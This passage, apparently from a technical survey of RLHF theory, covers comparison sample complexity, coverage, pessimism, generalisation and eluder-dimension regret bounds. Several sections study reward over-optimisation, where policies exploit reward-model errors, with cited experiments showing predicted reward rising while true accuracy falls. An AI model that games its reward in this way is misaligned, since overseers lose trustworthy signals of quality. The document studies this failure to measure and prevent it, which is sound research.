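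but this covers only the repetitions of a single question. The proof multiplies it by the number of different questions, about $d\log(\sqrt d/\varepsilon)$. Under Bradley-Terry, $p_0-\tfrac12$ is about $\varepsilon/(4\sqrt{d-1})$, so the total grows like $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithms.

The formulas given by Ge and colleagues do not support their claim that this is much better than passive learning under Bradley-Terry. For the same distance $\varepsilon$, maximum likelihood on passively collected comparisons needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers if the comparisons vary enough in every direction, which is a factor of $d$ fewer than the active learner needs. Both figures are upper bounds, so this does not prove that passive learning is better. The active learner's clear advantage is that it does not depend on someone else's data to vary every feature.

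The method needs the learner to produce two responses with a prescribed feature difference. That is easy if the features are the options themselves, such as sums of money or shares of a budget. For text, it means writing two answers, one of which scores exactly 0.25 higher than the other on accuracy and 0.75 lower on brevity. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is a challenge for language models. They argue that RLHF resembles active learning because developers carefully select the pairs they show to people. But developers often select a whole batch before anyone has answered, while the halving method needs each answer before it can form the next question.

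## From predicting comparisons to choosing responses

A VC bound limits the error on new comparisons drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Training a policy against the reward model changes that distribution. The policy moves towards responses with a high predicted reward, which can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overestimates it. Errors are therefore more common among the policy's responses than among the responses that people compared. The two assumptions first differ here, because linear rewards can still support a guarantee for the new responses, while a finite VC dimension alone cannot.

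### How optimisation finds the errors

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives 1,000 responses equally often, and the reward model is wrong only about the worst one, which it ranks first. A greedy policy always gives the response with the highest predicted reward, so it gives the worst one every time.

Best-of-$n$ sampling lies between these two policies. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. In the example it returns the worst response whenever that response is among the draws, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$. If the true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the results are:

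| $n$ | Chance of returning the worst response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.01 |

The average true reward peaks at about $n = 31$. By then the best of the good draws is already in the top 3% on average, so further draws improve it very little, while each one adds to the chance of drawing the bad response. The predicted reward keeps rising as $n$ grows. Researchers call it reward over-optimisation when more optimisation raises the predicted reward but lowers the true one.

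### Limiting how far the policy moves

A simple bound controls this effect without any assumption about the reward class. Let $e(x,y) \ge 0$ measure the reward model's error on a single response. It could be 1 for a misjudged response and 0 for any other, or it could be the distance between the learned and the true reward. Suppose the training responses came from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the new policy makes no response more than $C$ times as likely as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ did. Then for every prompt

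$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,e(x,y) \;\le\; C\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e(x,y),$$

so the expected error under the new policy is at most $C$ times the average error on the training source.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, $C$ is at most $n$. The method can return a response only if at least one of the $n$ draws produces it, and the probability of that is at most $n$ times the probability that a single draw produces it. With $n = 16$ and an average error of 0.001, the expected error is therefore at most 0.016. In the example, it is 0.0159. For the greedy policy, $C$ is 1,000, so the bound is 1, and the expected error in the example is also 1.

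A VC bound controls errors on pairs, and the factor is larger for these. If both responses in a pair come from the new policy, the pair can be up to $C^2$ times as likely as before, or 256 times for best-of-16.

The KL penalty also limits $C$. If the predicted rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective makes no response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. With $R = 1$, this factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ but about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model assigns the one bad response a reward of 1 and the other 999 a reward of 0, the policy produces the bad response 0.3% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 13% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. A fairly small change in $\beta$ can therefore determine whether the penalty protects against an error of this size.

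The largest ratio can be a pessimistic measure if the policy concentrates on only a few responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use an average in its place,

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the expected error under $\pi$ by $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ is at most $n^2/(2n-1)$, which is about 8.3 for $n = 16$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expected error is then at most about 0.29.

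Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid a dependence on coverage. For any procedure that works from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the learned reward, and any coverage level $C^\star$ from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a problem in which some policy with coverage at most $C^\star$ beats the procedure by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^\star\varepsilon^2}$. More computation does not help, because the procedure lacks information about the true reward.

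### Response coverage and feature coverage

These bounds all depend on response coverage, which compares the probability of each response under the new policy with its probability in the training source. For text, this can make the bounds useless. If the training source spreads its probability evenly over $10^{30}$ sensible responses, a new policy that always gives the same one of them has $C = 10^{30}$. If the training source never produces that response, $C$ is infinite.

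With linear rewards, coverage of the features can be enough. Suppose people compare an accurate but long response, with features $(1,0)$, and a brief but inaccurate one, with features $(0,1)$, equally often with a response that is neither, with features $(0,0)$. Nobody has ever seen a response that is both accurate and brief. A policy that gives it has infinite $C$. But the matrix of feature differences is

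$$\Sigma = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12 I,$$

and for the difference $v = (1,1)$ between the new response and $(0,0)$,

$$\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v} = \sqrt{2+2} = 2.$$

The same calculation gives $\sqrt2$ for the accurate response that people did compare. So the error bar for the unseen response is only 1.4 times as long as the bar for a response that appeared in half the comparisons, and both shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

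VC dimension alone can't give such a result. Suppose we add a feature that is 1 for the accurate and brief response and 0 for the other three. The VC dimension of the comparison class rises from 2 to 3, which is still finite, and the learner predicts comparisons from the old source about as well as before. But the enlarged class allows any reward for the accurate and brief response, and every ranking of the four. The comparisons never varied the new feature, so they contain no information about its weight, and the learner cannot know whether that response is the best or the worst. The error bar gets longer for the same reason. The original, shorter bar is correct only if the values of accuracy and brevity add up, with no interaction between them.

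### A policy that fails at every sample size

Zhu and colleagues use the difference between coverage of responses and coverage of features to construct a problem in which maximum likelihood followed by greedy choice keeps failing as the data grow. The problem has one prompt, four responses and true weights $\theta^\star = (-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. The third feature is a dummy that lets the weights sum to zero.

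| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after an unlucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,1,0)$ | $-0.9$ | about 1.5 |
| 2 | $(1,0,0)$ | $-1.0$ | about 1.4 |
| 3 | $(0,0,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $(0,1,0)$ | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between responses 1 and 2, and only one is between 2 and 3. Response 3 is truly better than response 2 by 1, but under Bradley-Terry people still pick response 2 about 27% of the time. If that happens in the single comparison, the only observation about $\theta_1$ favours a positive value. The likelihood then increases with $\theta_1$, so the fitted value is as large as the limit on the length of the weight vector allows. The greedy policy therefore gives response 1, whose true reward is 1 lower than that of response 4. The fitted rewards in the table are for large $n$ and the paper's limit of $B = 2$.

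For large $n$ the expected loss is therefore about 0.27. The theorem states a lower bound of 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. The written proof covers only $n$ above 500, but the bound holds for smaller $n$ too. After the unlucky answer, the fitted $\theta_1$ is positive whenever response 1 wins at most 80% of its comparisons with response 2, and in some small samples it is positive above that share as well. For every $n$, $\theta_1$ is positive in more than 70% of these cases, so the expected loss is at least about $0.27 \times 0.7 \approx 0.19$.

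More comparisons of the same kind make the learner's predictions more accurate without improving its choice. The pair it misorders makes up only $1/n$ of the source, so the resulting prediction error goes to zero, while the policy's expected loss does not. Response 1 appears in all but one of the comparisons, but people almost always compared it with response 2. If the reward model overestimates both rewards by the same amount, its estimate of the difference between them is still correct. Seeing a response often therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its reward relative to the alternatives.

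Response 4 never appears in the data, but the learner can still estimate its reward accurately. It differs from response 3 by $(0,1,0)$, which is also the difference between responses 1 and 2, a pair people compared $n-1$ times. A better method could use this information.

### Pessimism

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose is to score each policy by the lower end of its error bar, so that a high estimate counts for little if the data barely support it. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the error bar needs a reference point. Let $v$ be a fixed feature vector, and let $u_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x[\varphi(x,\pi(x))]-v$ be the average features of a policy's responses relative to it. The pessimistic score is

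$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta\cdot u_\pi - f\sqrt{u_\pi^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u_\pi},$$

where $f$ is the bound on the error in the fitted weights from the previous section. The learner picks the policy with the highest score. The choice of $v$ doesn't affect the ranking by estimated reward, but it can make the error bars much longer or shorter. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb.

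In the four-response problem, response 3 is the reference point, so its score is exactly 0. For response 2 the square root is $\sqrt n$, because only one comparison in $n$ varied the first feature. This cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in $f$, so the error bar stays the same size however many comparisons there are, and responses 1 and 2 keep scores well below 0. For response 4 the square root is close to 1, so its error bar shrinks as $n$ grows. The learner gives response 3 until that bar is shorter than about 0.1, and response 4 after that. With $C = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the switch happens at about 216,000 comparisons. This is slow, but the policy loses only 0.1 until then.

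The proof of the general guarantee splits the suboptimality into three differences:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the true average reward, measured relative to the same reference point. The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The last bracket is at most zero whenever the error bars hold, because the score is then never above the true reward. What remains is how much the score underestimates the best policy, which is at most twice that policy's error bar. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and with the factor of two absorbed into $C$,

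$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}\;\sqrt{u_{\pi^\star}^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u_{\pi^\star}}.$$

Without the penalty, the last bracket would be the amount by which the reward model overestimates the response a greedy policy chooses, and the learner would need good estimates for every response it might choose by mistake. Pessimism requires the data to cover only the best policy's features, averaged over prompts. The guarantee also holds if we replace the best policy with any other, so if the data cover the best responses poorly, the learner still does about as well as the best policy that the data do cover well.

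No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Let $\Lambda$ be an upper limit on the second square root, with $v = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$. Zhu and colleagues show that for $d > 6$, $\Lambda \ge 2$ and large enough $n$, every method has suboptimality of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem. Their construction has $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. At every prompt, response 1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than response 2, but only a share $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve response 1 (2% when $\Lambda = 10$). The learner therefore has about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ comparisons per prompt involving response 1, so it cannot detect a difference much smaller than $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.

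This form of pessimism needs fixed features and an error bar for every policy, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They regard the KL penalty as a substitute and say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for it. The reason is only partial, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy's responses, while the theorem requires features that the comparisons covered. A policy under a KL penalty never gives a response that the reference policy never gives, so it can't choose the accurate and brief response in the earlier example. In the four-response problem, if the reference policy mostly gives responses 1 and 2, a strong penalty would make the new policy mostly give them too, even though they are the two worst.

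Huang and colleagues implement pessimism about responses in another way, without any features. Their procedure draws many responses, then accepts or rejects them to penalise large values of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ more severely than KL does. They prove that it achieves the best possible dependence on $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ and that extra draws don't make it worse. Best-of-$n$ sampling has neither guarantee. It can be optimal if the largest density ratio is small and $n$ is well tuned, but a large $n$ provably leads to over-optimisation.

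### Two bounds from 2026

The results so far concern errors in the learned reward. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a policy trained on $n$ prompts also does well on new ones. It assumes a linear reward that lies in the class, bounded features and weights, and a KL penalty. It also assumes that the learner has access to the true rewards on the training prompts, so $n$ is the number of prompts, not comparisons.

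The proof uses algorithmic stability, meaning that the penalised objective changes little at any prompt when one training prompt is replaced and training is repeated. If this holds, performance on the training prompts is close to performance on new ones. To show stability, the proof needs a feature coverage condition. Every possible feature vector must lie almost entirely in the span of the directions in which the features of the policy's responses to the training prompts vary. The part outside that span must be at most of order $1/n$.

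Under these assumptions, a fully optimised policy has suboptimality of the order of $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Stopping training after $T$ steps adds a term of the order of $T^{-1/4}$ if each step of gradient ascent uses all the prompts, or $T^{-1/8}$ if it uses only one. Reducing this term to $1/\sqrt n$ takes about $n^2$ steps in the first case and $n^4$ in the second. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million steps or a trillion. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the suboptimality fell roughly as predicted.

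Li and colleagues' bound, which they describe as independent of dimension, still depends on it through a constant that contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the policy's feature covariance matrix. If features have length at most $C$, the eigenvalues add up to at most $C^2$, so with $k$ varying directions the smallest positive one is at most $C^2/k$. The bound therefore grows at least like $\sqrt{k/n}$. This can still be an improvement if only a few of the $d$ directions ever vary. The coverage condition is also demanding because it applies to all possible prompts. If one prompt in a million concerns chess and has a feature of its own, a training set without a chess prompt doesn't cover that feature.

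They criticise earlier work for assumptions about data coverage that rarely hold for language models. This criticism is fair for results that recover every weight, but it applies less to the pessimistic bound, which needs coverage only for the features of one good policy.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, drop linearity and keep the error in the reward model. They bound the gap between a policy's measured objective, which uses the learned reward, and its true objective. For a fixed policy, rewards between 0 and 1, $n$ prompts and $K$ sampled responses per prompt, the gap is with probability at least $1-\delta$ at most

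$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big)(1+2\beta\tau)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}\;+\;\mathcal{C}(\pi)\sqrt{L}\;+\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big|\ell-\ell^{\tau}\big|.$$

The part with $n$ and $K$ is sampling error. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training source, and $\mathcal{C}(\pi)$ is the square root of the average density ratio, here taken over prompts as well as responses. In the last term, $\ell$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and $\ell^\tau$ is $\ell$ cut off at $\pm\tau$, as developers often do to keep training stable. Lowering $\tau$ reduces the sampling error but moves the measured penalty further from the real one.

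With 10,000 prompts, 4 responses per prompt, $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling error is at most 0.033. If the reward model has a typical error of 0.1 and the policy departs from the training source as far as best-of-16 sampling does, the middle term is 0.29. A million prompts would reduce the sampling error to 0.003 but leave the middle term unchanged. Only a better reward model, or comparisons closer to the responses the policy now gives, would reduce the middle term.

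Choosing the policy after seeing the evaluation data increases the sampling error. For a choice among $M$ saved versions of the policy, the bound adds $\log M$ to the logarithm under the root and changes the 4 to an 8. Tang and colleagues' result does not need linear rewards, so they present it as more general than Li and colleagues' result. But the coefficient $\mathcal{C}(\pi)$ measures response coverage, and it is infinite for the accurate and brief response that nobody had seen. The bound also limits only the error in a policy's measured value, so a poor policy can satisfy it if its value is measured accurately.

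### Over-optimisation in experiments

Experiments on over-optimisation need a measure of true quality that the policy doesn't train on, such as accuracy when the task has correct answers. Huang and colleagues applied best-of-$n$ sampling to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using an existing reward model and several language models. As $n$ increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the predicted reward of the chosen answers kept rising. Accuracy did not fall with the pessimistic procedure.

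*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical task, the training score and a separate quality score, measured on questions from another source, rose together until about step 240. The quality score peaked there at 31.2%, then declined while the training score rose to 72%, widening the gap between them from 29 to 44 points. In a science task, the quality score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. These rubrics did not come from human comparisons, so having too few comparisons cannot explain the decline. A fixed rubric that omits part of what makes an answer good is more like a misspecified reward class, and measuring quality on questions from another source adds a distribution shift.

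Training can also fail almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and compared it before and after on 320 questions held out from training. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and only 4 the other way round. Its answers became longer by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. The early checkpoints already showed the divergence:

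| Training step | Predicted reward | Accuracy on 84 questions | Logged KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $-0.350$ | 50.0% | 0.0009 |
| 30 | $-0.342$ | 44.0% | 0.0020 |
| 45 | $-0.088$ | 33.3% | 0.0073 |

Accuracy fell by 17 points, although the logged KL values are small. If those values referred to whole responses, accuracy on the same questions could have changed by about 8 points at most. Either the values are averages per token, which would make the divergence for a whole answer far larger, or much of the early drop is chance, which is possible with 84 questions. A low logged KL is therefore weak evidence that a policy has stayed within the range where its reward model is accurate.

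The best-known measurements date from 2022, when Gao and colleagues let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose like the square root of the KL divergence and later fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how this depends on the number of comparisons $M$. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. For a KL budget $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

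$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Both limits come from picking the best of many responses. A KL budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses, and the best of $N$ independent normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the learner can't tell the others apart. Going from 1,000 to a million relevant comparisons raises the limit set by the comparisons only from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like $\log(pM)$, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising it by only about 0.7.

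To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to judge up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those judgements. The predicted shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gain and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in $M$. It also held with noisy judgements and with both optimisation methods they tried.

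The good fit is somewhat surprising, because if rewards are independent, comparisons give no information about responses outside them. Trained reward models score new text, and they would be of little use if they had learned only about the responses in the data. But the fit concerns how the gain grows with $M$, and other accounts also predict that it flattens. With linear rewards and good feature coverage, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks like $\sqrt{d/M}$, so the gain levels off as it approaches its maximum. The two accounts differ most for very large $M$, where the gain under independent rewards keeps growing slowly without limit if there are always more responses to compare.

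## When the learner chooses what to ask

In most of the guarantees so far, people made all the comparisons before training began. Developers can also keep collecting comparisons during training by showing people the current policy's responses. The learner then influences which responses people judge, as in the halving method for linear weights. But people can judge a good response only after the learner has found it, and a finite VC dimension does not limit how long the search takes.

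### A hidden prize

Suppose one of $N$ responses to a prompt has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. The reward class has $N$ members, one for each response that could have reward 1. Its VC dimension is 1, since no member assigns reward 1 to two responses. The comparison class also has VC dimension 1, because the first response in a pair is strictly better only if it is the one with reward 1. Prediction is easy even without data, since a learner that predicts 0 for every response is wrong about only one in $N$, or 0.1% for $N = 1{,}000$.

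Finding the prize is much harder, even when the learner can query any response and see its exact reward. Each 0 rules out only one response, so in the worst case the learner needs $N-1$ queries to narrow the candidates to one. Searching in random order helps little. To have a 90% chance of identifying the prize among 1,000 responses, the learner needs 899 queries and then a guess. With infinitely many responses, no fixed number of queries is enough, although the VC dimension is still 1.

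If rewards are linear in $d$ features, the search can be much shorter. The learner can query $d$ responses whose feature vectors are linearly independent and solve $d$ equations for the weights. For example, if the features are accuracy and brevity, and a response with accuracy 1 and brevity 0 has reward 2 while one with accuracy 0 and brevity 1 has reward 1, the learner can calculate the reward of every other response, however many there are. The queried responses don't have to be good. In *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* (2023), Hanneke and Yang contrast this with trying a fixed list of responses to find one that is nearly optimal, which would take exponentially many queries in $d$.

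The hidden-prize rewards are also linear, but only with $N$ features, one for each response. The rule of $d$ queries then gives $N$ queries, as many as asking about every response.

### Eluder dimension

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure how often a learner's queries can still surprise it. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use the following version. Write $x$ for a prompt together with a response, and fix a true reward $r^\star$ in the class and a scale $\varepsilon > 0$. Take a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and give each $x_i$ a rival reward $r_i$ from the class such that

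$$|r_i(x_i)-r^\star(x_i)| > \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j<i}\big(r_i(x_j)-r^\star(x_j)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

Each rival reward nearly agrees with the true reward on all earlier queries but disagrees on the current one. The eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest such sequence of queries, over all choices of the true reward in the class and all scales at or above $\varepsilon$.

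Suppose a learner sees the exact reward of each response it queries. At each step it keeps the reward functions that fit all the answers so far, finds the highest value that any of them gives to any response, and queries that response. This value is at least as high as the true reward of the best response, because the true reward function is among those kept. So if the answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the predicted value, the queried response is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Otherwise, the function that made the prediction fitted every earlier answer but was off by more than $\varepsilon$ on this one. This can happen at most as many times as the eluder dimension, which therefore limits how long the search takes.

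Theorists call this rule optimism in the face of uncertainty. It is the opposite of the pessimism that helped when the dataset was fixed. Overestimating a response does lasting harm if nobody ever checks it, but a learner that can query the response soon finds out that it is worse than predicted.

In the hidden-prize example, suppose the prize is at position $N$ and the learner queries responses 1 to $N-1$ in order. Let the $i$-th rival put the prize at $i$. This rival agrees with the truth on all earlier queries and differs from it by 1 on the $i$-th, so the eluder dimension is at least $N-1$ for any scale below 1. It cannot be larger, because the rivals must differ from one another and from the truth, which leaves only $N-1$ possible rivals. The eluder dimension thus equals the worst-case number of queries.

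For linear rewards, suppose first that each rival matches the true reward exactly on the earlier queries but differs on the current one. The difference between the rival's weights and the true weights is then orthogonal to every earlier feature vector but not to the current one. The current vector is therefore linearly independent of the earlier ones, which can happen at most $d$ times.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ adds a logarithm. Let the features have length at most 1 and the weights length at most $R$, and define

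$$V_i = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4R^2}\,I+\sum_{j<i}\varphi(x_j)\varphi(x_j)^\top.$$

The error $\Delta_i$ in the rival's weights satisfies $\Delta_i^\top V_i\Delta_i \le 2\varepsilon^2$. Since the rival is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on $x_i$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $\varphi(x_i)^\top V_i^{-1}\varphi(x_i) > \tfrac12$. This is the squared factor that determined the error bars for linear rewards, so a surprise is possible only where the error bar is still long. Adding $x_i$ to the data multiplies the determinant of $V_i$ by more than $3/2$. But the determinant can't grow that fast for long, because its eigenvalues add up to at most $m + d\varepsilon^2/4R^2$ after $m$ queries. Combining the two facts gives

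$$\left(\tfrac32\right)^{m/d} \le 1+\frac{4R^2m}{d\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ten features, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sequence can have at most 224 queries, however many responses there are. In general the bound is of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$, which Li and colleagues show is the best possible.

A small eluder dimension is sufficient for a short search, but not necessary. Suppose the responses are numbered 1 to $n$, and the reward is either 0 everywhere or 0 before some unknown position and 1 from there on. The eluder dimension is $n$, because the learner could query the responses in order and be uncertain of each reward until it asks. But response $n$ is best, or tied for best, under every reward function in the class, so the learner can choose it without asking anything.

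For yes/no functions, these two examples are essentially the only obstacles. Li and colleagues define the star number as the size of the largest hidden prize within a class, where any member of the class can serve as the background in place of all zeros. They define the threshold dimension as the size of the largest ordered pattern of the kind just described. If $k$ is the larger of these two numbers, the eluder dimension lies between $k$ and $4^k$, so it is finite exactly when the star number and the threshold dimension are both finite.

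### A single ReLU unit

Hidden prizes also occur in classes with few parameters. A ReLU unit, a standard component of neural networks, calculates a linear function of its input and replaces negative values by zero:

$$r(x) = \max\{\theta\cdot\varphi(x)+b,\;0\}.$$

It has $d+1$ parameters, and its pseudo-dimension is at most $d+1$. The VC dimension of its comparisons is at most proportional to $d$, because the first response wins exactly when two linear conditions on the parameters hold. Li and colleagues nevertheless prove that if $(\theta,b)$ can have length up to $R$, the eluder dimension is at least

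$$\left(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2} \qquad\text{for } \varepsilon < R/4.$$

The proof places many points on the unit sphere so that the inner product of any two is at most $1-\varepsilon$. For a point $u$, the unit with $\theta = u$ and $b = -(1-\varepsilon)$ gives $u$ the reward $\varepsilon$ and every other point the reward 0, because it is positive only on a small cap of the sphere around $u$. If the available responses lie at these points, they form a hidden prize. The number of such points that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. With ten features, $R = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 310 million.

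A prize of 0.01 may be too small to matter, but larger prizes are also hard to find when there are more features. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $R = 2$ the bound is $2^{d/2}$, which is about $10^{15}$ for 100 features. Units that are zero on nearly all responses cause this difficulty. If random responses often give a positive reward, the learner soon finds $d+1$ positive-reward responses with independent features, and can solve for the parameters as in the linear case.

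Statisticians call increasing functions of a linear score generalised linear models. If the function's slope always lies between $\mu$ and $L$, the eluder dimension is at most of the order of $d(L/\mu)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is useless for the ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs. The lower bound also shows that the condition on the slope cannot be removed. When Li and colleagues wrote, it was not known whether the factor $(L/\mu)^2$ was necessary.

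### Is a small eluder dimension just linearity?

Most known classes with small eluder dimension are linear or generalised linear, or have few inputs or few members. If there were no others, regret bounds in terms of the eluder dimension would add little to the theory of linear rewards. Li and colleagues give a different example, in which each response has $d$ yes/no properties and some unknown subset of them matters. The reward is 1 if the response has an even number of the relevant properties and $-1$ if it has an odd number. The eluder dimension of this class is at most $d$, but writing its rewards as an increasing function of a linear score takes at least $2^{d/2}-1$ features, which is 1,023 when $d=20$.

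The proof of the upper bound uses linear algebra in which $1+1 = 0$. A query can surprise the learner only if its vector of properties is independent, in this arithmetic, of the earlier ones. The class is therefore linear, though not over the real numbers. A second result suggests that a small eluder dimension doesn't always depend on some kind of linearity. For a fixed true function, there are classes of yes/no functions on $N$ inputs that have eluder dimension 4 but need at least on the order of $N^{1/9}/\log N$ features. The proof shows that such classes exist by counting, without constructing one, and a version for every possible true function remains a conjecture.

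Mathematically, the answer is therefore no, but neither example resembles a plausible human preference. A reward that changes sign whenever a single relevant property changes would be very strange. For realistic rewards, there is still little evidence that eluder dimension covers much more than generalised linear models.

### Regret bounds for RLHF

A learner that collects comparisons as it goes shows people both good and bad responses. Theorists measure its performance over all rounds by the regret, which is the sum of the policy's shortfalls. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall goes to zero.

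In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) gave the first such bound for preferences with general function classes. In each of $K$ rounds the learner runs two policies, and a person compares the two results. Each function in the class gives the probability of preferring one result to another, so the preferences need not come from rewards. A policy's shortfall is the probability that the best policy's result would be preferred to its own, minus one half. This definition requires a policy that wins at least half the time against every other, but Wang and colleagues point out that one always exists if policies may randomise.

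The algorithm keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats, and then runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain. The part of the regret that comes from learning the preferences is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d_{\mathbb T}\,K\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)},$$

where $d_{\mathbb T}$ is the eluder dimension of the preference class and $\mathcal N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate all its members closely. A second term covers learning how the environment responds to actions, which is unnecessary for a language model that simply writes text. When the preference probabilities are linear in $d$ features, the bound becomes about $d\sqrt K$, and Chen and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound. The average shortfall is then about $d/\sqrt K$, or 0.01 for ten features and a million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

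Under Bradley-Terry, the probabilities are a logistic function of a linear score, so the slope condition matters again. The bound on the eluder dimension contains the squared ratio of the steepest slope to the flattest. This factor is 1.6 if reward differences stay between $-1$ and 1, but about 1,400 if they can reach 5. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient.

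Wang and colleagues show how to reuse ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, which expect a numerical reward for everything they try. Their interface stands between such an algorithm and the human judges, and keeps a set of candidate rewards. When the algorithm requests the reward of a response, the interface proceeds as follows:

1. If all the candidates nearly agree on how much better the response is than a fixed reference response, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
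2. Otherwise it has people compare the response with the reference response many times, and converts the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the logistic function.
3. It then discards the candidates that fit the accumulated answers badly.

The interface consults people only when the candidates still disagree, which can happen at most $d$ times, where $d$ is the eluder dimension. Ignoring logarithms, the total number of comparisons is at most on the order of $d^2/(\alpha^2 g^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function and $g$ is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate. For $d = 10$, rewards between 0 and 1, and $g = 0.1$, this is about 260,000 comparisons. The bound doesn't depend on how many responses the algorithm tries, so a long training run can use the same amount of human work as a short one.

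Both methods need to keep track of which rewards or preferences remain possible, which is hard for a neural network. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* removes this requirement when the objective includes a KL penalty. In each round the learner takes one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, has a person compare them, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and switches to the policy that is optimal for the new fit. It uses no optimism. For a finite class of $M$ rewards between 0 and 1 that contains the true one, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

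$$e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log(MT/\delta),$$

where $d$ is a version of the eluder dimension for reward differences. The paper describes this as logarithmic regret, compared with the usual $\sqrt T$. (Its $d$ is a sum over rounds that itself grows at least like $\log T$, so the formula gives $(\log T)^2$, still far below $\sqrt T$ for large $T$.)

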